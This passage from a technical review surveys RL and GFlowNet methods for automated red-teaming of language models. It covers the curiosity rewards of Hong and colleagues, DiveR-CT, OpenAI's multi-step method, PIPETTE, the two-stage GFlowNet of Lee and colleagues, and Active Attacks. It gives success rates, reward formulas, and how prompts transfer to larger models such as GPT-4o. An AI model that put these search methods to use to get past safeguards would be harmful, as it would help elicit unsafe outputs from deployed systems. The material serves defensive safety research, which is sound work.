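The searcher was GPT-2, a language model with 137 million parameters, trained with PPO. Hong and colleagues compared it with ordinary RL, with two ways of prompting an untrained searcher, and with an RL method that rewards variety in the target's replies. On a text-continuation task, with GPT-2 also as the target, the curiosity method drew about as many toxic replies as ordinary RL and wrote much more varied prompts. On two targets trained to follow instructions, a version of GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter Dolly, it drew more toxic replies as well as writing more varied prompts. Rewarding variety in the replies worked less well, because the searcher could get different answers by asking nearly the same question repeatedly.

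Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) later repeated the comparison on the instruction-following GPT-2 in *DiveR-CT*. Ordinary RL succeeded with 88.5% of its prompts and the curiosity method with 86.8%, but the curiosity method scored 0.570 on a SelfBLEU-based measure of diversity, compared with 0.037 for ordinary RL. This second group's results confirmed that, on a weak target, the novelty terms greatly increase variety and barely lower the success rate.

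The entropy bonus contributed little of this. When Hong and colleagues used it without the novelty terms, embedding diversity rose slightly and SelfBLEU diversity did not change. In theory it should matter more. If the list of earlier prompts stopped growing, the same steps as for the KL penalty would give the optimum

p(x) = q(x)^(1/11) exp(S(x)/0.011) / Z,

where S(x) is the harm score plus the novelty terms and any gibberish penalty. The exponent 1/11 is β/(β + λ), and 0.011 is β + λ. A million-to-one ratio between two equally harmful prompts, which a KL penalty alone would preserve, would shrink to about 3.5 to one. That also explains the need for a separate gibberish penalty, since the reference model has almost stopped enforcing natural text.

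Hong and colleagues also attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained extensively to avoid toxic replies, and found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier called toxic. Sixteen people who each tried for five minutes found none. However, the four examples in the body of the paper are innocuous questions with confused answers. In one, Llama-2 replies that children cannot give their parents any kind of support, which the classifier rates as 85% likely to be toxic. At least some of the 196 prompts therefore reveal failures of the classifier more than of Llama-2.

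### A reward that changes during training

For a fixed list of earlier prompts, the formula above defines a single best distribution. But each batch of prompts joins the list and lowers the novelty of similar ones, so the best distribution keeps changing during training. A GFlowNet's target, R(x)/Z, stays the same throughout, so researchers can at least ask how close the searcher has come to it. The final state of a searcher with a novelty reward reflects whatever was still novel at the end, so the useful product is the collection of successful prompts from the whole of training.

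Zhao and colleagues point out that the opposite problem appears when the list becomes long. Suppose it holds 10,000 prompts, and one unusual prompt has an average similarity of 0.1 to them. A hundred exact copies raise that average only to about 0.109, so the searcher can keep repeating the prompt and still earn nearly the full novelty reward. Zhao and colleagues instead average over the 16 most similar earlier prompts, much as novelty search does. After 16 copies, all the nearest neighbors are identical to the prompt and its novelty is at the minimum.

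This change to the curiosity method improved all four diversity measures, some only slightly. For example, the SelfBLEU score went from 0.829 to 0.834, and the average embedding distance from 0.355 to 0.387. These gains are small compared with the difference between having a novelty reward and having none.

### OpenAI's multi-step method

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) let the searcher see the earlier attacks that the reward compares with its next one. A language model first produces thousands of varied goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether a reply meets it. The searcher then receives one goal at a time, along with an example attack that usually doesn't work, and writes a series of attacks aimed at that goal. After each attempt, the searcher learns whether the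 attack succeeded and whether it was too similar to previous ones.

The reward for each attack is the product of several factors, including a measure of success, so a failed attack gets almost no reward for being new. Another factor penalizes length, because a searcher can otherwise make its attacks look more original by adding irrelevant text. The first attack in a series also has to resemble the example, which keeps attacks on different goals distinct. Each later attack has to differ from the most similar earlier attack in its series.

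In the multi-step design, novelty depends mainly on a short series of earlier attacks that is part of the searcher's input, so the same attack after the same series earns roughly the same reward early and late in training. This removes most of the changing-reward problem found in the curiosity method, where novelty depends on thousands of earlier prompts that the searcher can't see. However, the searcher can still use the same few tactics in every series.

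Attacks on different subjects can share a style. For example, they may all request a satirical article. To measure style separately from subject, Beutel and colleagues find the directions in embedding space along which the example attacks for different goals vary, remove those directions from each attack's embedding, and compare what is left.

The method was tested on GPT-4 Turbo, with searchers about the size of GPT-3.5. The next table shows results for attempts to elicit unsafe replies, averaged over three training runs and over series of ten attacks. Both diversity columns show average distances between embeddings, and the last column is calculated after removing the subject.

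| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward maximization | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, single-step training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, multi-step training | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Multi-step training with the style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The judging questions contributed less to this than the paper's title suggests. In a follow-up with one run per setting, Beutel and colleagues found that the reward for resembling the example made the attacks more diverse, but the questions alone did not. The searchers mostly satisfied a general moderation classifier, which supplied half of the success score, rather than their assigned goals. The multi-step searchers met their goal only 3% of the time, as measured by the judging questions.

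The other experiment was on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the target reads. The questions were essential there because no general classifier can tell whether a reply followed a hidden instruction. The same reply might be right for another user. Success rose from 2% without training to 35% with the full method. Style diversity was 0.62 with the full method and 0.56 with single-step training, but the single-step figure varied by 0.15 between runs.

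### Why the curiosity method did worse in later papers

The curiosity method does poorly in several papers that use it as a baseline. Beutel and colleagues describe its attacks as "fairly uniform to the human eye". Zhao and colleagues report that its success rate dropped sharply on Llama-2 and Llama-3. Lee and colleagues report that it found nothing on Llama-2 and Google's Gemma-2b-it.

Some of the difference comes from how each group ran the test. Hong and colleagues scored every prompt from the whole of training, while Lee and colleagues sampled new prompts from the searcher after training. Scoring all of training favors a method that keeps moving on from old exploits. Beutel and colleagues compared new prompts only with those in the last ten batches, so their searcher could return to an exploit once it no longer appeared in those batches. They also tested the searcher on series of ten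 attacks, which it had not been trained for, and its success rate was high on the first attack and fell afterward. The 69% average has a standard deviation of 42 points, as one would expect if two runs worked and the third mostly failed.

These differences can't explain the result on Llama-2, because Lee and colleagues also looked through the prompts from training and found no good ones. They used a different classifier, and the earlier count of 196 included questionable cases, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

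Sparse reward is another possible explanation. Lee and colleagues suggest that it is why their own GFlowNet did worse on safety-trained targets, and it should affect any method that learns from successes. But it can't be the whole explanation, because plain reward maximization succeeded on some of the same targets. On Gemma, REINFORCE reached a 98% success rate by writing almost the same prompt every time.

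The fixed weights of the novelty terms probably explain much of the rest. On a weak target, harmful replies are common from the start, so the harm score can influence training alongside the novelty terms. But when the target is well defended, the harm score stays near zero while every unusual prompt earns a novelty reward, so the searcher learns to write varied, harmless text. This fits the experiments by Lee and colleagues, in which the method's prompts for Llama-2 were highly varied and none succeeded. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weights may need tuning for each model or task, though they used the same ones throughout. Beutel and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues kept those weights for harder targets.

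Zhao and colleagues' method, *DiveR-CT*, supports this explanation. It also rewards novelty, but it only requires the harm score to meet a threshold, for example an average of 0.7, instead of maximizing it. During training, the weight on harm increases when the score is below the threshold and decreases when it is above. On Llama-2 and Llama-3, DiveR-CT had a higher success rate and produced more varied prompts than the curiosity method. Novelty rewards can therefore work on safety-trained targets if the balance between novelty and harm adjusts to the target's difficulty.

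Differences between implementations make all these comparisons less certain. *RedRFT* (2025) implements plain PPO, the curiosity method, *DiveR-CT* and two other methods in a shared codebase, so they differ only in their novelty rewards and constraints.

### Newer novelty rewards

Researchers have tried several ways to keep a novelty reward stable. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), on automated testing of the hockey video game NHL26, trains agents one after another. Each new agent gets no reward for strategies similar to its predecessors' strategies. The list of excluded strategies does not change while an agent trains, so each agent has an ordinary, fixed objective. However, every addition to the list requires a separate training run.

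*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), which concerns training models to reason, gives a bonus to correct answers that are unusually improbable under a frozen copy of the starting model. The standard of novelty therefore stays fixed, but the bonus doesn't take earlier answers into account, so a model can keep earning it with the same improbable answer. *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty against a growing memory of earlier responses and also limits the bonus to correct ones. In red-teaming, limiting the bonus to successes prevents a searcher from earning it with harmless prompts, but doesn't help the searcher find its first success, which was the original purpose of novelty search.

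Even a stable reward for successful attacks can fail to lead to different faults if it measures wording. On Dolly, Hong and colleagues' searcher sometimes wrote incomplete sentences on many subjects, exploiting the target's tendency to continue a text instead of answering it. These prompts have varied embeddings, but a developer might regard them as one fault.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in two recent RL methods for prompt injection, RL-Hammer and PISmith. The RL-Hammer paper had already reported that its searcher could satisfy diversity rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Against one target, PISmith, which uses an entropy bonus, succeeded on 69% of the training tasks, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer. But the target was easier to break after RL training on PISmith's attacks than after training on RL-Hammer's: the strongest of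 three new attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time in the first case and 27.5% in the second. Training on PISmith's attacks gave the worse defense in three of the four comparisons.

*PIPETTE* computes its reward by comparing attack strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack diverts the target, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of basic strategies, and a second language model rates from 0 to 1 how completely the dictionary explains a new attack. The reward is one minus that rating for a successful attack and zero for a failed one.

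He and colleagues rebuild the dictionary at intervals during training, keeping all the old descriptions and adding only those that the previous dictionary explained poorly. They explain that if the dictionary never changed, the searcher could find one strategy missing from it and repeat that strategy indefinitely, and that if it covered only recent attacks, the searcher could return to strategies it had dropped. Adding only the poorly explained descriptions prevents a common strategy from crowding out the others, a problem that a growing list of prompts also causes for an average.

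To check coverage, He and colleagues built dictionaries from each method's successful attacks and measured how well they explained attacks from a separate collection. On the smaller of two targets, the coverage score leveled off at about 0.20 for RL-Hammer and reached about 0.60 for *PIPETTE*. Models that went through the full procedure resisted at least 90% of adaptive attacks on one benchmark. That procedure combines the new search with a new way of training the target, so the stronger defense can't be attributed to the novelty reward alone.

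## The first GFlowNet red-teaming experiment

On safety-trained targets, the curiosity method tends to produce varied prompts that fail, while plain reward maximization tends to produce one prompt that works. In 2024 Lee and colleagues first used a GFlowNet for red-teaming, to find prompts that were both varied and successful. The GFlowNet searches for harmful prompts, and then a fresh copy of the searcher learns to imitate the best ones. They present imitation as a finishing step that takes little compute, but on well-defended targets most of the improvement appears only after this step.

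### The reward and its two temperatures

The target replies to each prompt five times, and the scorer rates every reply between 0 and 1. Let G(x) be the geometric mean of the five ratings (the fifth root of their product) and q(x) the prompt's probability under the reference model. The reward is then

R(x) = G(x)^(1/β) × q(x)^(1/γ).

The temperatures β and γ control how strongly the reward favors harmful replies and natural wording. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1 and γ to 1, which makes the reward G(x)¹⁰q(x). KL-penalized RL would have the same target distribution if it used log G(x) as its reward and a penalty of strength 0.1, but the RL methods in the paper's comparison used the raw harm score as their reward.

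A single low score sharply reduces the geometric mean. Suppose four replies score 1.0 and the fifth, a refusal, scores 0.001. The ordinary average is 0.8, but G(x) is only 0.25, and its tenth power is one in a million. If only one of the five replies is harmful and the other four score 0.001, the tenth power falls to 10⁻²⁴. The searcher therefore learns to generate prompts that almost always elicit harmful replies. It gets little reward for prompts that cause failures in only some of a target's replies, although such failures can be common at the scale of deployment.

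The searcher is GPT-2, the same small language model that Hong and colleagues used. Before the search, it trains on 3,003 harmful prompts from two public datasets. A copy of the trained model serves as the reference model, so "natural" text here means text that resembles known harmful requests. The search starts close to attacks that people have already written, and the reward discourages it from moving far from them.

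Harm and naturalness are hard to balance. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three grammatical prompts that all have harm scores above 0.9. The logarithms of their reference probabilities are about −26, −83 and −88. With γ at 1, an ideal sampler would produce the most natural prompt more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others, although a developer would want to see all three. Length probably explains some of the gap, since the most natural prompt has 10 words and the others have 16 and 17, and each extra word lowers the probability of the whole prompt.

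Changing the temperatures causes other problems. A lower β would give harm more weight, but Lee and colleagues expect the searcher would then exploit the scorer's errors with unnatural text. With a low γ, it would write natural prompts but neglect harm.

### Searching with stored prompts

The first stage runs for 5,000 steps and uses the trajectory balance loss on batches of 128 prompts. About half of each batch is new, and the rest comes from a replay buffer of earlier prompts and their scores. For about half of the new prompts, the searcher samples words more or less randomly than usual. Trajectory balance can learn from all these sources without reweighting.

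*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025), which built on the same code, reports that the program discards the prompts with the lowest reward when the buffer is full. A successful prompt can therefore keep influencing the searcher long after the searcher has stopped producing it.

During the search, the program also saves each new prompt that has a harm score above 0.7 and a reference log-probability above −100. The settings imply about 320,000 new prompts in a full run. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, 9,021 prompts (just under 3%) passed both tests.

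### Imitating the saved prompts

The second stage returns to the starting model and trains it to maximize the probability of the saved prompts. Perez and colleagues had fine-tuned Gopher in much the same way on its own successful prompts, but Gopher had generated those prompts before it was trained to search for failures.

This stage does not use rewards after the filter has chosen the prompts. A perfect imitator would produce every saved prompt equally often, whether it scored 0.71 or 0.99. All three example prompts pass the naturalness threshold, so their ratio of more than 10²⁴ to one would become one to one. The final searcher is therefore not a reward-proportional sampler. A failure mode's share of its output depends on how many prompts of that kind the program saved, which depends on where the first stage happened to search.

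Imitation also minimizes the forward KL divergence from the saved collection to the searcher, which penalizes the searcher for leaving out any part of the collection. Forward KL requires samples from the ideal distribution, and the saved prompts substitute for them, but only for the failure modes that the first stage found.

For Llama-2, the second stage ran for 1,000 steps of 2,048 prompts each, or about 227 passes through the collection. A model can memorize a lot of short text in that many passes. But the final searcher was probably also writing new prompts, because only 62.7% of its prompts succeeded, while every saved prompt had scored above 0.7.

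### Results on five targets

The targets were an instruction-following GPT-2, Dolly-v2-7b, Gemma-2b-it, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Lee and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier as the scorer for GPT-2 and Dolly, and Meta's Llama Guard for the other three, which had all had safety training. They sampled 10,000 prompts per method for each target and measured the success rate and the average embedding distance.

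Against GPT-2 and Dolly, the GFlowNet found many varied, successful prompts without the second stage. Against the three safety-trained targets, its success rate dropped sharply, while the two-stage method's prompts remained varied and successful. With Llama-3.1 as the target, the two-stage searcher succeeded with 81.1% of its prompts at an average distance of 0.829. Replacing the GPT-2 searcher with Llama-3.2-1B, which is about ten times larger, raised the success rate to 92.7% and barely changed the average distance, which was 0.833.

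REINFORCE collapsed to generating a single prompt repeatedly, even though its objective included a KL penalty. The curiosity method, PPO with novelty rewards, produced no prompt that scored above 0.2 against Gemma or Llama-2. It did somewhat better against Llama-3.1 but still far worse than the two-stage method.

An unsuccessful searcher can score high on average distance between prompts because the average includes failed prompts. Lee and colleagues point out that a random searcher would be the most diverse. They therefore also grouped the prompts by harm score and measured the distances within each group. The two-stage searcher's prompts were about as varied in the high-scoring groups as in the low-scoring ones, so its diversity did not come only from its failures.

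### Transfer from Gemma to other models

For the transfer test, Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each searcher trained against Gemma-2b-it and tested them on ten other models. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for Gemma and four of those models. In few-shot prompting, an untrained GPT-2 receives five harmful prompts and writes another.

| Method | Gemma-2b | Llama-2-70b | Llama-3-70b | Gemma-1.1-2b | Mistral-7b |
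|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 18.31 | 7.71 | 20.34 | 17.47 | 25.48 |
| Starting model | 3.94 | 0.16 | 2.08 | 0.91 | 6.26 |
| REINFORCE | 98.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.81 |
| PPO with novelty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GFlowNet alone | 11.57 | 4.59 | 13.21 | 12.28 | 43.64 |
| GFlowNet with imitation | 85.16 | 22.94 | 52.01 | 77.16 | 66.63 |

(The paper's appendix gives 26.71% and 14.99% for the first two methods on Gemma, without explaining the difference.)

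The two-stage method's success rate ranged from 23% to 77% across the ten models. It did worst on the three Llama-2 models and best on Gemma-1.1-2b, a close relative of the model it had trained against. REINFORCE scored 90.81% on Mistral and zero on the other nine. Because its prompts were almost identical, each of its transfer results amounts to one prompt tried about a thousand times, so the high score on Mistral doesn't mean that it found much wrong with that model.

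After thousands of training steps, the GFlowNet alone had a lower success rate than few-shot prompting of an untrained model with five examples, both on Gemma and on all ten other models except Mistral. The prompts the GFlowNet generated during training were evidently much better than its final output, since imitating them raised the success rate on Gemma from 11.57% to 85.16%.

In a separate test, Lee and colleagues tried prompts from the searcher trained against Llama-2 on GPT-4o, a proprietary OpenAI model. About 65% succeeded, roughly the same rate as on Llama-2. A search on a small open model can therefore reveal failures in a much larger closed one.

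### What the temperature does in practice

Lee and colleagues also repeated the training with β from 0.01 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01, and at 1.0. At 0.01, the reward contains the 100th power of the harm score, so a prompt that scores 0.9 receives less than a thirty-thousandth of the reward of an equally natural prompt that scores 1.0. At 1.0, halving the harm score only halves the reward, which is a tiny effect when the naturalness of prompts can differ by a factor of 10²⁴.

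With imitation, the searcher's prompts stayed both successful and varied across the sweep. Without it, the searcher wrote either prompts that often succeeded but were much less varied, or varied prompts that seldom succeeded.

The filter explains much of this stability. It applies the same thresholds whatever β was during the search, so β affects only which prompts the search visits. The balance between success and variety, which β used to control, now depends largely on the thresholds. They are easier to adjust than β because the program has already stored the scores and only the short second stage has to run again. The sweep varied only β, so it doesn't measure how sensitive the results are to the thresholds.

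### The GFlowNet as an explorer

Since the second stage contributes so much, Lee and colleagues tested whether it would work as well on prompts from a different search. They used PPO with novelty rewards to train a model to attack Llama-2, then applied the filter to every prompt it generated during training. None passed, compared with 9,021 from the GFlowNet, so there were no prompts to imitate in the second stage.

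The starting model's success rate on Llama-2 was 0.17%. At that rate, it would have succeeded about 540 times in 320,000 attempts without any learning, though some of those prompts might have failed the stricter filter. The GFlowNet collected many times that number. The PPO searcher probably became worse than its starting point, perhaps because of its novelty terms.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the GFlowNet objective, because the GFlowNet searcher also had a replay buffer, sampled some of its prompts more randomly, and used a reward based on the logarithm of the harm score, which is more sensitive to differences between low scores. Yun and colleagues note that PPO can't naturally train on stored prompts, so the buffer is partly a benefit of trajectory balance. But an off-policy RL algorithm with the same buffer and reward might have found as much.

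Two other sources of prompts for the second stage were worth testing. REINFORCE must have sampled other prompts before it converged on one, and its training history might have contained enough successes to imitate. Few-shot prompting is even simpler. The few-shot prompts from the transfer test succeeded 8.13% of the time on Llama-2, so 320,000 of them would include about 26,000 successes. Many might closely copy the examples they were based on, and some would fail the filter. Still, imitating the filtered few-shot prompts might have produced part of the improvement without a GFlowNet.

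The strongest support for treating the GFlowNet as an explorer comes from comparing its final output with that of the imitator. Bartoldson and colleagues report results for the first stage alone with the larger searcher, Llama-3.2-1B, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every prompt succeeded, but the average distance was only 0.32. The two-stage method reached a much better 0.833 for the same pair of models, with slightly fewer successes. This comparison is approximate because the two papers may have used different versions of Llama Guard. The larger searcher ended its first stage with too little variety, while the small GPT-2 searcher had too few successes. In both cases, imitating prompts from the whole search gave a better result than sampling from the final searcher.

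Bartoldson and colleagues also changed the search so that several copies of the searcher wrote prompts into a shared buffer while another machine did the training. When the buffer was full, it discarded the oldest prompts instead of the worst ones. On GPT-2, going from 4 to 64 processors raised success from 94.5% to 97.6% and average distance from 0.42 to 0.49. More searching therefore improved both measures within this design, although the original single-machine version had a higher average distance of 0.65. Against Llama-3.1, a larger buffer with more use of old prompts raised the distance from 0.35 to 0.37 but lowered success from 98.1% to 94.8%.

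### Training costs and reuse

Against Llama-2, REINFORCE took five days and seven hours to train, and PPO with novelty took four days and seven hours. The GFlowNet stage took just under 42 hours and imitation another two, less than 5% of the two stages' combined time. The RL methods therefore didn't fail for lack of training time. The replay buffer presumably accounts for part of the time saved, because a stored prompt needs no new replies from the target.

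The stored prompts are also useful against other targets. Lee and colleagues took the prompts from the search against Gemma-2b-it, scored them again with replies from a new target, and repeated only the filtering and imitation. On each of five new targets, the adapted searcher produced more successes than the unchanged Gemma searcher. A developer testing several versions of a model could run one long search, then adapt the searcher to each version without repeating the search. The adapted searcher would still depend on the prompts the first search had visited, so it could easily miss a fault that only the new version has.

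### Using the prompts to repair Gemma

In a cross-attack test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-2b-it for each search method, using 1,024 of that method's prompts paired with refusals, and then attacked every copy with every method.

The two-stage searcher succeeded 3.75% of the time against the copy trained on its own prompts and between 81% and 92% against the other five copies. Training Gemma on prompts from the GFlowNet alone left the success rate at 88%, no lower than before. Few of those prompts had worked, so the fine-tuning mostly taught Gemma to refuse requests it had already handled safely.

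None of the other methods succeeded more than 1.7% of the time against the copy trained on two-stage prompts. Most of them had rarely succeeded against the original Gemma either, so this is weaker evidence of broad protection than it seems. REINFORCE was the exception, succeeding 98.45% of the time against the original, but its one prompt failed against all six fine-tuned copies, including those trained on completely different prompts. The table's row for the copy trained on PPO's prompts is also doubtful, because each GFlowNet searcher has the same success rate there, to two decimal places, as it had against the original Gemma.

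On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the repaired model's scores changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. These tests don't measure whether it started refusing harmless requests.

### Limits of the scorer and the targets

The paper names the scorer as its main limitation, since whether a reply is harmful often depends on social context. An experiment in the appendix shows how badly a poor scorer can mislead the search. When the hate-speech classifier replaced Llama Guard, the prompts that the two-stage searcher wrote against Llama-2 included requests for violence against groups with invented names. Llama-2 refused, but the classifier scored the exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard scored them 0.02 or less. The prompts were varied but all exploited the same error, so variety among findings does not protect against a scorer that makes one mistake across many subjects.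 REINFORCE and PPO with novelty had the same problem with that classifier.

Lee and colleagues also mention the computation needed to get several replies from the target for every new prompt, and the risk that attackers could use prompts that transfer to commercial models. They suggest filtering out harmful replies with the classifier used in training, but this would protect only against failures the classifier recognizes.

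All the targets in the main comparison are old and small by 2026 standards, with at most eight billion parameters. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about searches against current frontier models, where successes may be much rarer and a searcher as weak as GPT-2 might not find enough of them to start learning. Newer tests have also raised doubts about how varied the method's prompts are. Yun and colleagues found that the prompts concentrated on a few kinds of harm, even with the imitation stage. When Kwon and colleagues ran the GFlowNet code against a newer target, with a newer version of Llama Guard, about 94% of 1,024 prompts succeeded, but the successes formed only about 18 clusters.

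## Retraining the target during the search

The narrow GFlowNet prompts that Yun and colleagues reported came from the 1.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5, a larger searcher than GPT-2. The GFlowNet samples they print are all requests, in different words, for ways to find out where someone lives or is. The samples from REINFORCE and from PPO with novelty are all about getting into computer networks or disrupting them. Yun and colleagues' method, Active Attacks, removes the reward for such prompts by training the target to refuse them during the search.

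*MART* (2023) had already alternated between attack and repair over several rounds, mainly to make the target safer. Violations fell by 84.7% as measured by a reward model, but by only 53.7% as judged by human raters. Active Attacks also uses the repairs to steer the search.

### Five rounds of search and repair

The search takes 5,000 steps, in five rounds of 1,000. The first round is an ordinary GFlowNet search against the original target, with a replay buffer. Whenever a prompt scores above a threshold, the program also adds it to a permanent collection.

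After the round, the program instructs the target to refuse each prompt in the collection and records the refusals. It then fine-tunes the target for 200 steps on the prompts paired with those refusals. Finally, it resets the searcher to its starting weights, empties the replay buffer, and begins the next round against the repaired target, so a search of five rounds includes four repairs.

Emptying the buffer is necessary because its scores come from an older version of the target and would keep drawing the searcher toward faults that no longer exist. Resetting the searcher to the starting model helps it find new exploits, because the starting model still writes about many subjects, while a searcher that has converged on one exploit rarely writes anything else.

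After the last round, a fresh copy of the searcher learns to imitate the collected prompts, as in Lee and colleagues' method. The final repair of the target uses prompts from all the rounds, so it doesn't depend only on the order of the earlier repairs.

### What retraining does to the reward

The reward for a prompt is q(x) exp(S(x)/0.1), where q(x) is its probability under the reference model and S(x) is its average harm score. A score of 1 multiplies a prompt's weight by about 22,000. Suppose an easy exploit makes up 1% of the reference model's prompts and a hard one 0.001%, both always score 1, and everything else scores 0. An ideal sampler would produce the easy exploit more than 99% of the time and the hard one 0.1% of the time. If retraining the target lowers the easy exploit's score to 0, the hard one's share rises to 18%, and harmless prompts make up most of the rest. Retraining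 changes the distribution that a GFlowNet should converge to, so it can help even a GFlowNet that already samples exactly in proportion to reward.

A novelty bonus also makes earlier finds less attractive, but it doesn't change the target, and it is usually based on comparing texts, so a reworded exploit can earn it again. With retraining, which exploits lose their reward depends on how the target generalizes. If learning to refuse one version of a request makes the target refuse the others, they all lose their reward, including versions the searcher never wrote. The target can also generalize too far and start refusing everything on a subject, which would hide any other fault there.

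Retraining the target doesn't reward harmless prompts for being unusual, so it avoids the problem that the curiosity method probably had on safety-trained targets. However, it can't help a searcher find its first success, because until then there is nothing to train the target on.

### Results on four targets

The targets were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4b and Mistral-7B. For each search method, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each target on 1,024 of the method's prompts and then attacked that copy with six methods. All the RL methods had the same number of reward queries.

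The table gives the percentage of attacks that the targets withstood, averaged over the four targets and three runs. Two of the six attacks, few-shot prompting and the searcher's supervised starting model, fail about 98% of the time even against targets that have not been retrained. The third column excludes these two attacks and is calculated from the published averages.

| Source of the fine-tuning prompts | All six attacks | Without the two weak attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Attacks from GFlowNet with retraining |
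|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.59 | 10.26 | 3.45 | 11.25 |
| REINFORCE | 81.48 | 72.71 | 62.85 | 45.04 |
| PPO with novelty | 82.86 | 74.72 | 60.83 | 51.47 |
| GFlowNet | 91.00 | 86.68 | 97.89 | 71.86 |
| GFlowNet with retraining | 99.71 | 99.65 | 99.76 | 99.56 |

Targets trained on prompts from the retraining method withstood almost all attacks, including those by methods not used to produce those prompts. PPO with novelty succeeded against them 0.7% of the time, compared with 16% against targets trained on GFlowNet prompts. The 16% figure depends heavily on a few runs. On Gemma, judging from the figures, the GFlowNet-trained target withstood every PPO attack in two runs and none in the third, as one would expect if each PPO searcher was repeating a single exploit.

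Yun and colleagues also sorted prompts by the classifier's 11 hazard categories and based their own measure of diversity on those categories. On the Qwen target, the retraining method reached six categories, while the printed samples from each of the other methods all fall into one. Diversity increased over the first five rounds and then leveled off.

The GFlowNet search against the Qwen target took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and the repairs added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or about 6%. The repairs take little time because fine-tuning on a fixed set of refusals doesn't require new prompts, replies or scores at every step. The Qwen target was the smallest of the four, and the paper gives no timings for the others.

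### The "400 times" figure

The paper's best-known result comes from a cross-attack test on the Qwen target. After Yun and colleagues trained the target on GFlowNet prompts, 31.28% of the retraining method's attacks still succeeded, while only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's attacks succeeded after they trained it on the retraining method's prompts. In the abstract, they describe this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400-fold, and they kept the claim in the version for the machine learning conference ICML.

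The two rates measure opposite directions of attack. Their ratio mixes how well the method attacks with how well its prompts protect a target, so it doesn't mean that the method succeeds 400 times as often at the same task. The ratio is also unstable because the denominator is so small. If each of the three runs used 1,024 attacks, 0.07% is about two successes in total, and one more would have cut the ratio by a third. Averaged over all four targets, the rates are 28.14% and 0.24%, a ratio of about 120.

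A fairer comparison tests both methods against the same target, trained on a third method's prompts. Against targets trained on REINFORCE prompts, the GFlowNet succeeded 37% of the time and the retraining method 55%. Against targets trained on prompts from PPO with novelty, the rates were 39% and 49%. The retraining method was thus 1.2 to 1.5 times as successful in these tests. It has a larger advantage in how well its prompts protect a target trained on them.

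### The objective or the reward landscape?

Without retraining, replacing REINFORCE with a GFlowNet roughly halved the share of successful attacks, from 18.5% to 9.0%. Adding retraining reduced it to 0.3%. By this measure, retraining, which changes the rewards, improved coverage more than changing the training objective did. The drop to 9.0% may also be partly due to the GFlowNet method's replay buffer and imitation stage, rather than the objective alone.

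Retraining also works with other objectives. Yun and colleagues added it to REINFORCE and to PPO with novelty, and in cross-attack tests both became stronger than their ordinary versions. The full comparison of six attacks doesn't include these combinations, so we don't know whether REINFORCE with retraining would also protect targets 99% of the time. If it did, the GFlowNet objective would add little. But REINFORCE seems unlikely to do so with only five rounds, because a searcher that converges on one exploit per round would find few exploits.

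Another missing control is a searcher restarted five times against an unchanged target. Some of the benefit could come from pooling several fresh searches, although each would probably find the same easy exploits.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used ordinary RL, without a diversity bonus, to train a searcher to rewrite given requests so that they get past the target's safeguards. Against a fixed target, the searcher used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the target trained at the same time, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. But one model played both roles, so learning to defend may itself have changed how it attacked. Changing the target also wasn't sufficient to produce varied attacks, because the version with the least varied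 attacks trained against a changing target too, but without writing out private reasoning first.

In other experiments, updating the target did not prevent narrowing. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the searcher earned a reward only for success, and the program retrained the target 12 times without resetting the searcher. In all three runs, the variety of attacks on a given request ended at 61% to 63% of its starting level. In the follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the updates only delayed the narrowing. After 12 iterations, the searcher had kept 89% of its variety against a retrained target and 50% against a fixed one, with one run of each.

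Retraining is supposed to encourage exploration by removing the reward around known exploits. The repairs in the follow-up had not done this, which likely explains the result. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled earlier failures, and this advantage persisted after the target was updated. Each repair used at most 64 successful attacks and about 12 training steps, compared with 200 steps in Active Attacks, and the searcher kept its narrowed weights. The experiments therefore can't show whether stronger repairs or resetting the searcher would have changed the result.

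Training against several different targets also changes the rewards. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI searcher for prompt injection that trains alongside its targets. In preliminary experiments with a single target, the searcher often collapsed to a narrow class of attacks even though the target kept improving. Adding many targets, especially ones that were robust to different attacks, gave it an incentive to look for each target's particular weaknesses. In a test with nine fixed targets, the attacks it found against one often failed against others. A varied set of targets can therefore discourage a universal exploit even if none of them is retrained during the search.

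A GFlowNet's collapse has remedies other than changing the rewards. Kwon and colleagues blame the collapse on poor estimates of Z and noisy scores. They obtained more varied attacks without changing the target, by altering the loss and filtering the rewards.

### Access, modified targets and excessive refusals

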